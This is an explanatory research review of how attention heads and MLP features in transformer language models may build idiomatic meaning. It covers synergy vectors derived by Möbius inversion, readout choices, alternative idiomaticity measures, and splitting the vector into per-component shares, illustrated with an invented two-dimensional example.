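# Which attention heads and MLP features build idiomatic meaning in a language model

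## Idioms, the residual stream and the open question

An idiom is a phrase whose conventional meaning does not follow from the meanings of its words. "Kick the bucket" means "die", which a learner of English could not work out from knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean. "Kick the container" has the same grammar and nearly the same words, but a learner can understand it on first hearing because its meaning comes from its parts and the way they combine. Linguists call this property compositionality. Wold, Simon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Idiomaticity in Text Embedding Models with 𝜺-compositionality* that the principle belongs above all to formal semantics, and idioms are its traditional exception. Large language models, programs that learn from text to predict the next word, pick up the conventional meaning of many idioms, but it is still an open question which of their internal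 parts produce that meaning.

*A Multivariate Model for Representing Semantic Non-compositionality* (Farahmand, 2019) lists two other properties that non-compositional phrases usually have. Their words occur together unusually often (statistical association), and a near-synonym cannot replace one of them (non-substitutability). A phrase can have either property without being idiomatic. "Salt and pepper", for example, is a very frequent sequence, but its meaning is literal. If a part of a model responds as strongly to "salt and pepper" as to "kick the bucket", it is probably responding to familiar word sequences and may have nothing to do with idioms.

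The term "non-compositional" also presupposes some rule of composition. *From compositional to systematic semantics* illustrates this with "high seas", which becomes formally compositional if "high" can have one meaning before "wall" and another before "seas". To rule this out, a theorist has to restrict the functions that may combine meanings. Anyone who claims that an idiom has surplus meaning therefore has to say what its words contribute on their own and how those contributions combine. Computational linguists faced the same need when they represented words and phrases as vectors, long lists of numbers that a program learns from usage. *Domain and Function (2013)* describes one of the more successful tests for idioms, which compares the vector of the phrase as a single unit with the vector that results from combining its words. The closer the two are in direction, the more compositional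 the phrase probably is.

Linguists call an idiom decomposable when its words map onto parts of its figurative meaning. In "spill the beans", "spill" maps onto revealing and "beans" onto secrets, but in "kick the bucket", "bucket" matches no identifiable part of dying. Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, illustrate the difference with the passive: "the question was popped by him" can still report a marriage proposal, but "the bucket was kicked by him" is only about a bucket. However, they cite a 1994 norming study in which people rated fewer than half of the idioms consistently for decomposability. Their own measure, which hides one idiom word at a time from a language model and records how far the sentence's vector moves relative to a plain paraphrase, agrees only weakly with human ratings. Researchers who want to compare decomposable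 idioms with opaque ones therefore have no settled list to start from.

Many idioms also keep a usable literal reading. Pagliai, in *(Don't) Take This Literally*, tested 16 Italian idioms in dialogues, including "take by hand", which one speaker uses of a four-year-old at a Tokyo street crossing. People and the GPT models in the test both accepted literal continuations more readily after idioms that scored high on a mix of literal plausibility, decomposability and transparency. Without context, models tend to prefer the figurative reading. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages (2026)* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest figurative preference and only 51% accuracy on literal uses, against 64% for Mixtral, which had almost no preference. Only a handful of models were compared, so the link between preference and accuracy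 is suggestive at best. Still, an experiment on idioms has to track both readings at once. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, therefore chose 245 idioms whose literal meanings human raters had found plausible.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds its output to the vector at every token position. Oh and colleagues write the update as

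$$\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell} = \mathbf{x}_i^{\ell-1} + \mathbf{a}_i^{\ell} + \mathbf{m}_i^{\ell}$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output and $\mathbf{m}_i^{\ell}$ the MLP output. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The attention output is itself a sum over the layer's heads. After $L$ layers, then, the vector at a position is

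$$\mathbf{x}_i^{L} = \mathbf{x}_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{j}\mathbf{a}_i^{\ell,j} + \mathbf{m}_i^{\ell}\Big)$$

with $j$ running over the heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks (2026)* treats this additivity as the key feature of the design, since it lets researchers examine one head's contribution without having to interpret the whole network at once. There is a limit to what the sum can tell them. It is exact, but each term depends on everything that earlier layers wrote, and in a non-linear way. It shows what a component wrote and leaves open why.

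For each token, an attention head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, takes the weighted mix of their vectors, transforms it and adds the result at the current position. Only heads move information between positions, and in the models discussed here they move it only forwards. In "he kicked the bucket", the vector at "kicked" therefore can't contain information from "bucket". The model can represent the whole idiom only once it reaches the last word, which is why Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, measured the figurative meaning at the final token. Each head is also limited to reading and writing 256-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2-2B, the model Gomes studied.

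An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the outcome by another matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{m}_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\big(W_I^{\ell}(\mathbf{a}_i^{\ell} + \mathbf{x}_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

The intermediate values in the formula are the MLP's neurons. The MLP at "bucket" has no direct access to "kicked", but its input includes the layer's attention output, so it can respond to the combination of "bucket" and whatever information a head has just moved there from "kicked".

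Single neurons are hard to interpret. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, and *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* gives this as the reason for training sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks re-express a vector as a combination of a few active units from a very large set. According to *LangFIR (2026)*, the resulting features are much easier to interpret than individual neurons. A transcoder similarly replaces an MLP layer and expresses its output as a sum of a few features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where a feature for the name and a feature for sport combine into something like "discussion about basketball". A feature for "kick the bucket" as a whole, or for dying expressed as an idiom, would be of the same kind. Looking at features matters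 because every MLP adds something at every token. Finding that the layer 1 MLP takes part in idioms narrows the search but still leaves thousands of candidates.

### What the question asks

*A Compositional Calculus for Semantic Synergy in Language Model Embeddings* (Jansma, 2026) proposes a way to isolate an idiom's surplus as a vector. This synergy vector is the part of the phrase's vector that remains after Möbius inversion, a systematic form of subtraction, removes the contributions of all shorter spans. The question then becomes which attention heads and MLP features write a given idiom's synergy vector into the residual stream, at which token position and in which layer. To answer it, researchers have to identify the components, measure how much of the vector each one accounts for, and show that the same components do not do the same for a matched literal phrase such as "kick the container".

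People who ask which components "construct" idiomatic meaning may mean any of three processes, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Gathering combines information from the idiom's separate words. At "bucket", the model needs the information that "kicked" came earlier, and only attention heads can move that information between tokens. According to Gomes, this happens mostly in layers 0 to 2 of Gemma 2-2B.

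Converting turns the gathered words into the figurative meaning. This can happen at a single position, so MLPs are the obvious candidates, though a head that attends to its own token could do some of it. Gomes sees figurative meaning rise in layers 3 to 5 and calls the single-token operations crucial, but studies the exchange between tokens instead. Oh and colleagues assign the conversion to the MLPs in layers 0 to 3 of Llama 3.2-1B. Their evidence is that removing the output of these MLPs at the idiom makes figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. But removing early attention has much the same effect. The claim that attention gathers while MLPs convert therefore rests partly on what each component can do in a transformer, and less on a difference between the two experiments.

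Carrying is the step that moves the finished meaning to the position where the model predicts the next word. Oh and colleagues trace two routes to that position. The route through the word right after the idiom favours the figurative reading, and the direct route favours the literal one.

Research on how models recall facts has found a similar division. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds (2026)* summarises it: early MLPs enrich the subject of a statement with its attributes, information about the requested relation moves to the last position, and attention heads there extract the attribute that fits. Models may process idioms in the same order, but so far the parallel mainly suggests where to look.

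If switching off a head destroys the figurative reading, the head was necessary, but it may have written little or none of the synergy vector. It may only have copied a trace of "kicked" to the position of "bucket", where an MLP converted it into the figurative meaning. Or it may have carried the meaning onwards from "bucket", in which case switching it off would ruin the prediction even though the synergy vector at "bucket" was already complete.

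### Where the question stands

Jansma's results concern whole vectors. The synergy measure separates 107 idiomatic phrases from their literal partners very clearly in two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In the language models Qwen3-0.6B and Pythia-1B, the structure emerges mainly in the middle-to-late layers. Jansma fairly calls the method "a bridge toward hidden-state mechanistic analysis", since he doesn't use it to identify any heads or features.

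Oh and colleagues and Gomes both identify attention heads and layers and test them by intervening on the model. Oh and colleagues measure the probabilities of likely next words, and Gomes measures how closely the idiom's vector resembles that of a plain paraphrase such as "he died". Neither measures the synergy vector. The heads they identify are mostly in the first few layers, well before the depth at which Jansma finds the surplus, so we can't assume that these heads write it. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have identified MLP features that respond to idioms and shown that they matter.

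Two papers from that month bear on the question but don't settle it. In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on each layer's vectors to tell idiomatic from conventional sentences. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose with depth to 0.975, or 39 of the 40 sentences. In Gemma-3-1B, it peaked at 0.85 at layer 0 and fell to about chance by the end. The Gemma result is more informative because layer 0 is the input, before any head or MLP has added anything, so the classifier must have relied on the words themselves. The conventional sentences, such as "the dog is outside", do not match the idioms in grammar or vocabulary, so high accuracy at any layer is weak evidence of idiomatic meaning.

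Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, did intervene on their models by swapping residual-stream vectors between metaphorical and literal sentences. The swaps had strong effects at the final full stop and at the token before it. In Llama 3.1 8B, exchanging only a 16-dimensional part of the vector in layer 11 flipped the model's label from "metaphoric" to "literal", or back, in about 79% of cases. These results locate the effect at a position, a layer and a subspace, but they do not identify which components wrote to that subspace, and a label for metaphor is different from the meaning of a particular phrase. The noun data was also meant to exclude idioms, although one test sentence, "the puzzle is rocket science", uses a phrase that Gomes counts among his eight idioms.

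There may also be no short list of components. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) merged the vectors of words into those of larger constituents at various layers of eight models, and concluded that semantic composition does not happen in any one place. Their tasks involved definitions, synonyms and broader terms, so the result may not apply to idioms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models (2026)* raises a related problem with the search methods. The usual procedure takes a dataset that represents a task and returns one circuit, on the unstated assumption that the model uses a single mechanism for that task. That assumption is doubtful for idioms. *Memorization or Reasoning? (2025)*, a study of idioms in six languages, suggests that models combine memorised meanings with context and reasoning, especially for the more compositional idioms. "Spill the beans"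 and "kick the bucket" may well depend on different components, and a search that pools them could return a circuit that describes neither.

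## Computing the synergy vector of a phrase

To search for the components behind an idiom, researchers need a target they can compute for one phrase at a time, such as the synergy vector. Jansma treats the phrase's vector as a sum of contributions, one from each span in it, and solves for the contribution of the whole phrase. His abstract gives the definition in words. The formulas and worked numbers below follow from that definition but are not his. Information theorists use "synergy" differently, to mean the information that several sources provide only jointly. For example, *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) measures how much two premises together help to predict a claim.

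### Subtracting the shorter spans

The method predates its use on language. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (Jansma, 2025) illustrates the idea with genetics. Geneticists can measure a person's height but can't directly observe how much a single gene variant added to it. If height is a baseline plus one contribution per variant, they can work out the contributions by comparing people with different variants. If variants interact, the sum also needs a term for the combination.

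The same bookkeeping works for phrases. Let $f(S)$ be the vector that a model produces for a span $S$, and $g(S)$ the part that $S$ contributes beyond all the shorter spans inside it. The requirement is

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} g(T)$$

where $T$ runs over every span in $S$, including $S$ itself. A single word contains no shorter span, so $g(1) = f(1)$. For two words the sum is $f(12) = g(1) + g(2) + g(12)$, which gives

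$$g(12) = f(12) - f(1) - f(2)$$

A three-word phrase has six spans: three words, two pairs and the whole. Subtracting the five shorter contributions from $f(123)$ and simplifying leaves

$$g(123) = f(123) - f(12) - f(23) + f(2)$$

The middle word returns with a plus sign because it belongs to both pairs, so subtracting both pairs removes it twice. Longer phrases follow the same pattern. Every shorter span lacks the first word, the last word or both, so it is enough to subtract the two spans that are one word short and add back their overlap:

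$$g(1 \ldots n) = f(1 \ldots n) - f(1 \ldots n{-}1) - f(2 \ldots n) + f(2 \ldots n{-}1)$$

Four vectors are therefore enough for a phrase of any length from three words upwards.

The Möbius inversion theorem gives the same coefficients by a rule that works for any division of a whole into parts. In one form of the rule, the whole has coefficient 1, and each smaller part has minus the sum of the coefficients of all larger parts that contain it. In "kick the bucket", only the whole phrase contains "kick the", so "kick the" has coefficient −1, as does "the bucket". "The" is in all three of these spans, so its coefficient is −(1 − 1 − 1) = +1. "Kick" is in "kick the" and the whole phrase, whose coefficients add up to zero, so its coefficient is 0.

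Jansma's main claim in the 2025 paper is that the choice of parts determines what counts as an interaction. If the parts were all subsets of the words, "kick bucket" would be one of them, and subtracting its vector would remove any figurative meaning it contained from the synergy vector. Using only unbroken spans keeps that meaning in. Spans are also far more practical, because a five-word idiom has 31 non-empty subsets, many of which are strings that nobody would write.

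For two-word phrases, we must also decide whether to count the empty span, which is the overlap between the two words, as a part. Counting it adds a term $+f(\emptyset)$ to the formula, for which we could use the model's vector for an empty text. This matters if all of a model's vectors share a constant offset $c$. For three or more words, the formula has two plus signs and two minus signs, so $c$ cancels. For two words, $f(12) - f(1) - f(2)$ leaves $-c$, which only the empty span's vector can remove.

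An invented model with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. The first number stands for physical action and the second for death.

| Span | Idiom: "kick the bucket" | Literal control: "kick the basket" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole phrase | (3, 4) | (3.1, 0.4) |
| First two words | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Last two words | (2, 0.5) | (2.1, 0.2) |
| Middle word | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Synergy vector | (0, 3.5) | (0, 0.2) |

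For the idiom, the calculation is (3, 4) − (2, 0) − (2, 0.5) + (1, 0) = (0, 3.5). The physical action component cancels out. The calculation also removes the small death component that "the bucket" has on its own, perhaps because the idiom is so well known. For the literal control, the result is close to zero.

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see what the vector measures:

$$g(123) = \big[f(123) - f(23)\big] - \big[f(12) - f(2)\big]$$

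Putting "kick" before "the bucket" changes the vector by (1, 3.5), while putting it before "the" changes the vector by (1, 0). The synergy vector is the difference between these two changes, which is why Jansma also describes it as a discrete derivative.

The choice of phrase boundaries therefore strongly affects the synergy vector. "Kick the bucket yesterday" still means dying, but its own synergy vector should be close to zero, because "kick the bucket" is now one of the spans to subtract, which removes the death component. Something similar can happen inside an idiom. "Spill" can mean "tell a secret" by itself in informal English, so the vector for "spill the" may already contain part of the meaning of "spill the beans". A small synergy vector therefore does not prove that a model has failed to learn the idiom.

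### Idioms, names and steering

In Jansma's test on 107 pairs of idiomatic and literal phrases, the difference between the groups had a Cohen's d of about 1.80 in both embedding models, with p below $10^{-28}$. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen idiom would outscore a randomly chosen literal phrase about 90% of the time, and a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 82% of phrases correctly. The effect is large, but a fair number of phrases would still be misclassified, so anyone tracing a particular idiom should first check that its synergy vector is clearly larger than those of its controls in the model being studied.

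The measure also did better than alternative residuals, meaning other ways of subtracting the parts from the whole. The most obvious alternative is to subtract only the single words. For a three-word phrase, that leaves

$$f(123) - f(1) - f(2) - f(3) = g(12) + g(23) + g(123)$$

so the ordinary interaction between "the" and "bucket" counts as surplus along with everything specific to the idiom. The Möbius formula removes the two pair terms, which may explain some of its advantage.

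In a supporting experiment, the measure also distinguished proper names whose meaning does not come from their words. "Red Cross" would be such a name. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate how a model may learn an organisation-like meaning that differs from the sum of "red" and "cross". The experiment supports the measure but makes the later search for components harder, because a component that writes a large part of an idiom's synergy vector might retrieve stored meanings for fixed expressions in general. To distinguish such a component from one specific to idioms, researchers need both names and literal phrases as controls.

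Jansma also reports that the synergy vectors are steering directions, meaning that adding one to a phrase's embedding moves it towards an idiomatic interpretation. In the invented model, adding (0, 3.5) to "kick the basket" gives (3.1, 3.9), very close to the idiom's (3, 4). The definition guarantees some of this success, because it makes the idiom's vector equal to the part composed from its shorter spans plus $g$. It would be more informative if a direction computed from one set of idioms worked on others, or if adding it inside a language model changed the text the model then writes.

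The synergy vector may not point towards the right meaning, even when it is large. *IdioLink* (Hashiloni, Fadlon et al., 2026) tested 24 embedding models on a search task with 10,700 short texts. Each query used an expression either figuratively or literally, and the model had to find texts with the same meaning, including plain paraphrases without the idiom. Even strong models struggled and relied heavily on shared words and topics. So an embedding model might have a large synergy vector for "break the ice" that is far from the vector for "ease the tension". A simple check is whether the synergy vector of "kick the bucket" points in the same direction as the difference between the vectors for "die" and some neutral verb. If it doesn't, a component that writes the synergy vector may have little to do with the figurative meaning, however large its contribution.

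### How the readout position changes the result

So far $f$ has been "the vector of a span", but a transformer produces a vector at every token, so we have to choose which ones to use. We can take the vector at the last token or average the vectors over all tokens. In a longer text, the average can cover the whole text or only the idiom. Hashiloni and colleagues compare each model's standard embedding of a query with an average over the tokens of the marked expression. The choice matters because some choices produce a non-zero synergy vector even in a model that has learned nothing about idioms.

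Take a model in which every word is one token with a fixed vector $e_i$, and nothing passes between words. If the readout is the average, the vector for three words is $(e_1 + e_2 + e_3)/3$, the vectors for the pairs are $(e_1 + e_2)/2$ and $(e_2 + e_3)/2$, and the middle word is $e_2$. The formula then gives

$$g(123) = -\tfrac{1}{6}e_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}e_2 - \tfrac{1}{6}e_3$$

This residue can be large. If the three word vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the residue is about 70% as long as the phrase vector. It comes entirely from dividing by three in one place and by two in another. It shrinks quickly as phrases get longer. In a phrase of $n$ words, each outer word has the coefficient $-1/(n(n-1))$ and each inner word has $2/(n(n-1)(n-2))$.

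The table shows what remains in this model under three readouts if the empty span does not count.

| Readout | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | $-\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2)$ | $-\tfrac{1}{6}e_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}e_2 - \tfrac{1}{6}e_3$ |
| Sum over tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Last token | $-e_1$ | 0 |

Summing instead of averaging removes the problem in principle. But it won't help if the embedding model rescales every output to the same length, because rescaling also breaks the additivity the formula relies on.

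If the readout is the last token, the word embeddings $e_i$ cancel for every phrase of three or more words. For three words, the sum is $e_3 - e_2 - e_3 + e_2 = 0$. A two-word phrase gives $e_2 - e_1 - e_2 = -e_1$, so the "synergy" of a compound such as "hot potato" would include the negated embedding of "hot" before any head or MLP had contributed. Counting the empty span adds a constant but does not remove this term.

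The last-token readout also saves work in language models. Because information only moves forwards, the vector at "the" is the same in "kick the" and in "kick the bucket". Two runs of the model, on "kick the bucket" and on "the bucket", therefore provide all four vectors, since each run gives one at "the" and one at "bucket". Both runs should begin with the same start marker or neutral words. Otherwise "the" is the first token in only one run, and any special treatment of first tokens will affect the result.

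Even this readout cancels only the word embeddings. The model also represents grammar, which differs across the four spans: "kick the bucket" is a complete verb phrase, "the bucket" a noun phrase and "kick the" a fragment. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that averaging the internal vectors of sentences with the same structure yields a vector that captures much of their shared syntax, and that subtracting this vector strongly affects how similar such sentences look. If the model encodes grammar partly as an added vector, the four spans will contain different amounts of it, and there is no reason for these to cancel. Some literal meaning can also remain, since kicking a bucket is a specific kind of event that neither "kick the" nor "the bucket" describes.

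This is why every idiom needs matched literal phrases. "Kick the basket" has the same length and grammar as "kick the bucket" and shares its first two words, so two of the four vectors are identical and disappear when one synergy vector is subtracted from the other:

$$g_{\text{idiom}} - g_{\text{control}} = \big[f(\text{kick the bucket}) - f(\text{the bucket})\big] - \big[f(\text{kick the basket}) - f(\text{the basket})\big]$$

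In the invented model, the result is (1, 3.5) − (1, 0.2) = (0, 3.3). The comparison also removes most of the error from averaging. The residue falls from $-\tfrac{1}{6}e_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}e_2 - \tfrac{1}{6}e_3$ to one sixth of the difference between the model's vectors for "basket" and "bucket", which is small if those vectors are similar. One control is still not enough, because "basket" has its own associations. Averaging over several controls, such as "kick the basket", "kick the barrel" and "kick the container", makes the difference less likely to reflect a peculiarity of one noun.

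### Other measures of idiomaticity

The simplest alternative to the synergy vector is to add up the word vectors and measure how close the sum is to the phrase's vector. Nagar and colleagues did this for 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "dumbbell". They compared addition with five other ways of combining two words, including ridge regression, which learns from examples how to weight the words' dimensions. In three modern embedding models, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, the average cosine similarity to the actual compound (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction) was 0.772 for addition and 0.868 for ridge regression. Addition therefore gives a good first estimate of a literal compound's vector.

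Their results also show that a cosine can mislead without a baseline. Addition reached a cosine of 0.891 for BERT, an older model, which was higher than for any of the three newer models. But random, unrelated compounds in BERT were almost as similar to each other, so the high score is little evidence about composition.

Nagar and colleagues then invented 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough", and found that addition predicted them about as well as existing ones, scoring 0.862 against 0.854 in the Mistral model. They conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture, not their training data. Another possible explanation is that an average cosine isn't sensitive enough to detect meaning beyond that of the parts. The existing compounds include "hotdog" and "dumbbell", whose meanings a reader can't get from the parts, yet they score almost the same as invented compounds,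 which have no such additional meaning.

Subtraction is also sensitive to vector length, which cosine similarity ignores. Suppose two word vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with each other, and the compound's vector, also of length 1, lies exactly midway between them. Addition predicts the compound's direction perfectly, but $f(12) - f(1) - f(2)$ still has a length of 0.79 because the sum of the word vectors is much longer than the compound's vector. For two-word idioms, the error of a fitted regression may therefore be a better target than the raw synergy vector, although the regression requires training data and the Möbius formula doesn't. Neither approach settles how much an ordinary word's meaning may shift in context before the shift counts as idiomatic. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues criticize older word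 vectors for implying too much compositionality and transformers for placing no real limit on such shifts.

Wold and colleagues approach the problem through substitution. If meaning is compositional, two words that mean the same should be interchangeable in any phrase. Since perfect synonyms hardly exist, they compare distances instead:

$$\varepsilon(a, b, c) = \frac{d\big(\mu(a_c), \mu(b_c)\big)}{d\big(\mu(a), \mu(b)\big)} - 1$$

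Here $b$ is the original word, $a$ is a near-synonym, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the same sentence containing $a$ and $b$ respectively. The function $\mu$ gives the model's vector, and $d$ is cosine distance. One example sentence describes a marriage that exploded in midair and a search through the rubble for a "black box". Replacing "black" with "dark" removes the reference to a flight recorder, so the sentence's vector should move more than expected from the small difference between the two words, and $\varepsilon$ should be comparatively high.

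The raw value is hard to interpret because a sentence's vector depends mostly on the words outside the phrase, and distances between sentence vectors are on a different scale. Wold and colleagues therefore calculate a baseline from swaps that involve no idiom, such as "dark box" for "dim box". They use 275 two-word compounds in 825 sentences, with about five alternatives each, and test whether idiomatic compounds depart further from the baseline than literal ones. Most of the embedding models distinguished the two, to varying degrees.

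The two measures have different weaknesses. $\varepsilon$ works in full sentences, where context can make clear which reading is meant, and it never needs a vector for a fragment like "kick the". But it requires good synonyms, and a phrase like "salt and pepper" can resist substitution without being idiomatic. It is also a single number, so it can't be split into the outputs of individual attention heads and MLPs, as a vector in the residual stream can.

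The measure that Mi and colleagues use for decomposability is a number too, and it answers a different question. Two of their four summary scores describe how evenly the words contribute, based on the shift $\Delta_j$ that hiding each word causes. They convert the shifts into shares $p_j$ that add up to 1 and calculate, for example, the entropy:

$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Three equal shares give a score of 1.10, the maximum for three words, while shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.64. Because the formula uses only the shares, an idiom whose words all matter a lot can have the same score as one whose words hardly matter. The other two scores, the mean and the maximum of the $\Delta_j$, reflect how much the words matter. Mi and colleagues also found that idioms with higher model-derived decomposability were slightly less syntactically flexible, although linguists have usually expected decomposable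 idioms to be more flexible.

These numbers still help researchers choose which idioms to study. If "kick the bucket" has a large synergy vector, a high $\varepsilon$ for its content words and a paraphrase in the right direction, it is a good candidate for tracing. If the measures disagree, the researcher should find out why before looking for components, since the cause may be the readout, a poor synonym or a badly drawn phrase boundary.

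## Splitting the vector into what each head and MLP writes

The residual stream at the readout position is a sum of component outputs. The synergy vector adds and subtracts four such sums, so it splits exactly into one piece per component. No published paper appears to have done this for idioms, so the formulas and numbers for the split are derived from the definitions above rather than taken from an established method.

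### From four runs to one share per component

Let $c(S)$ be what component $c$ adds at the readout position when the model processes span $S$, and count the word embedding as one more component. Then $f(S) = \sum_c c(S)$, and for a three-word phrase

$$g(123) = \sum_c g_c, \qquad g_c = c(123) - c(12) - c(23) + c(2)$$

With the last-token readout, $g_c$ is the change that "kick" makes to the component's output at "bucket", minus the change it makes at "the". If "kick" doesn't change the component's output at either token, $g_c$ is zero. Any constant that a component adds to every token also cancels out.

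Each $g_c$ is still a vector with thousands of dimensions. To get a single number, we can project it on the unit synergy vector $\hat{g} = g / \lVert g \rVert$:

$$s_c = g_c \cdot \hat{g}, \qquad \sum_c s_c = \lVert g \rVert$$

The number $s_c$ is the component's direct share. The shares add up to the length of the synergy vector, so we can also express them as percentages. In practice the calculation has five steps:

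1. Run the model on each of the four spans separately, after the same start marker or lead-in words.
2. In each run, save what every head and MLP adds to the residual stream at the readout position, up to the layer where $f$ is read.
3. Combine each component's four outputs with the signs + − − +.
4. Project the result on the idiom's unit synergy vector.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for a matched literal phrase, project on the same vector as before, and subtract.

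The control has to use the idiom's direction because the control's own synergy vector is short and may point in any direction. With the last-token readout, two runs per phrase again provide all four outputs.

In the invented model, the synergy vector for "kick the bucket" was (0, 3.5), where the second number stands for death. Suppose one head and one MLP write most of this vector, and the control's 0.2 is divided as shown.

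| Component | Piece of the idiom's vector | Direct share | Share for "kick the basket" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.5 (14%) | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| MLP | (−0.1, 2.5) | 2.5 (71%) | 0.05 | 2.45 |
| Everything else | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 (14%) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | (0, 3.5) | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 |

The head and the MLP also write small amounts of physical action, but these cancel out, and the projection doesn't include them. The control reduces the head's share by almost a third but hardly changes the MLP's, so the head is less specific than the MLP.

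The shares add up even if the synergy vector is mostly noise, because every component helps determine the direction we measure it against. If all components wrote unrelated random differences, each would still have a positive share on average. The literal control doesn't correct this, since its outputs weren't used to calculate the direction. A better safeguard is to calculate $\hat{g}$ from the idiom after one set of lead-in sentences and the pieces $g_c$ after another set.

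The closest precedent is the method in *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025), which finds the attention heads behind any concept that a vector can represent. The method starts with a concept vector, such as the difference between the average residual streams of two sets of texts. It scores each head by the cosine similarity between the head's output and that vector, averaged over texts that express the concept, and keeps the heads with the highest scores. In a version of Gemma 2-2B, which has 26 layers of eight heads, five heads stood out clearly for each of four concepts.

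We could score heads against a synergy vector in the same way, but the result would differ from the direct share in two respects. Cosine ignores length, so a head that wrote (0, 0.01) in the invented model would get a perfect score while supplying 0.3% of the vector. Su and colleagues also use a head's output from a single run, so a head that writes something about death whenever a text concerns death would score highly on "kick the bucket". We could only tell how much of its output depends on the whole phrase by subtracting the shorter spans.

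### When the model rescales the vector

Language models usually normalise the residual stream before using it. In LayerNorm, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each dimension by a learned weight $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm is the same without subtracting the mean. If we read $f$ after this step, each run has its own scale, and the pieces become

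$$g_c = \gamma \odot \left[\frac{c(123)}{\sigma(123)} - \frac{c(12)}{\sigma(12)} - \frac{c(23)}{\sigma(23)} + \frac{c(2)}{\sigma(2)}\right]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension. For LayerNorm, we first subtract from each output the mean of its own entries. The pieces still add up exactly, and the learned offset cancels as long as we measure each $\sigma$ in its own run.

The drawback is that constant outputs no longer cancel. Suppose a component always writes the same vector of length 10, and the four scales are 2, 2, 1.6 and 2. Leaving $\gamma$ aside, its piece is 5 − 5 − 6.25 + 5 = −1.25 times the unit vector in that direction, even though its output doesn't depend on the phrase. The word embeddings stop cancelling for the same reason. Reading $f$ before the final normalisation is simpler where possible. In Gemma 2, each head's output still has to be rescaled, because the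 model also normalises the combined output of a layer's heads before adding it to the residual stream.

Exact shares also don't predict what would happen if a component's output disappeared, because $\sigma$ would change too. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measures this error for next-word scores. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, it compares direct attribution, which keeps the original scale, with the result of subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. The two differed by 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm, the difference was zero. Nobody has measured the error for synergy vectors, but a difference of a few percentage points between two heads' shares probably means little.

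### The writer and the cause

In the invented model, a component's direct share can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Suppose the MLP produces its 2.5 only if the head has first moved information about "kick" to the position of "bucket". Ablating the head (switching it off) then removes both its own 0.5 and the MLP's 2.5, leaving only (0, 0.5). The head wrote 14% of the synergy vector, but its total effect is 3.0 out of 3.5, or 86%.

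Ablating the MLP removes 71%, so the two total effects sum to 157%. The sum can exceed 100% because the same 2.5 depends on both the head and the MLP. It can also fall below 100%, for instance if two heads move the same information and either is enough. So we can't divide an idiom's meaning into percentages that each component "causes", as we can with what each component writes.

If attention heads gather the words of an idiom and MLPs convert them into its figurative meaning, the heads should have small direct shares and large total effects. A ranking by direct share would then put them well below the MLPs. To show that the MLPs depend on the heads, we have to intervene on the model. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) names path patching as the current way to establish such interactions. Researchers replace the information on one connection with its value from a contrasting prompt and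 measure the effect later in the model.

*DePass* (2025) offers a compromise that follows information through the layers without switching anything off. It splits each token's vector into additive parts, for example one for each input token, carries the parts through the model and projects them onto a chosen direction at the layer of interest. For an idiom, this could estimate how much of the death component at "bucket" comes from "kick". But if a neuron is active only when both words are in the context, its output has no natural division between them. Any method needs a rule for dividing it, and the estimate depends partly on that rule.

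### Where direct shares mislead

Each head's piece of the vector is non-zero even in a model with no knowledge of idioms. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so every word we add to a phrase takes weight from the others. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves a strong version of this for one-layer transformers, which can't represent any function that adds up a contribution from each token unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

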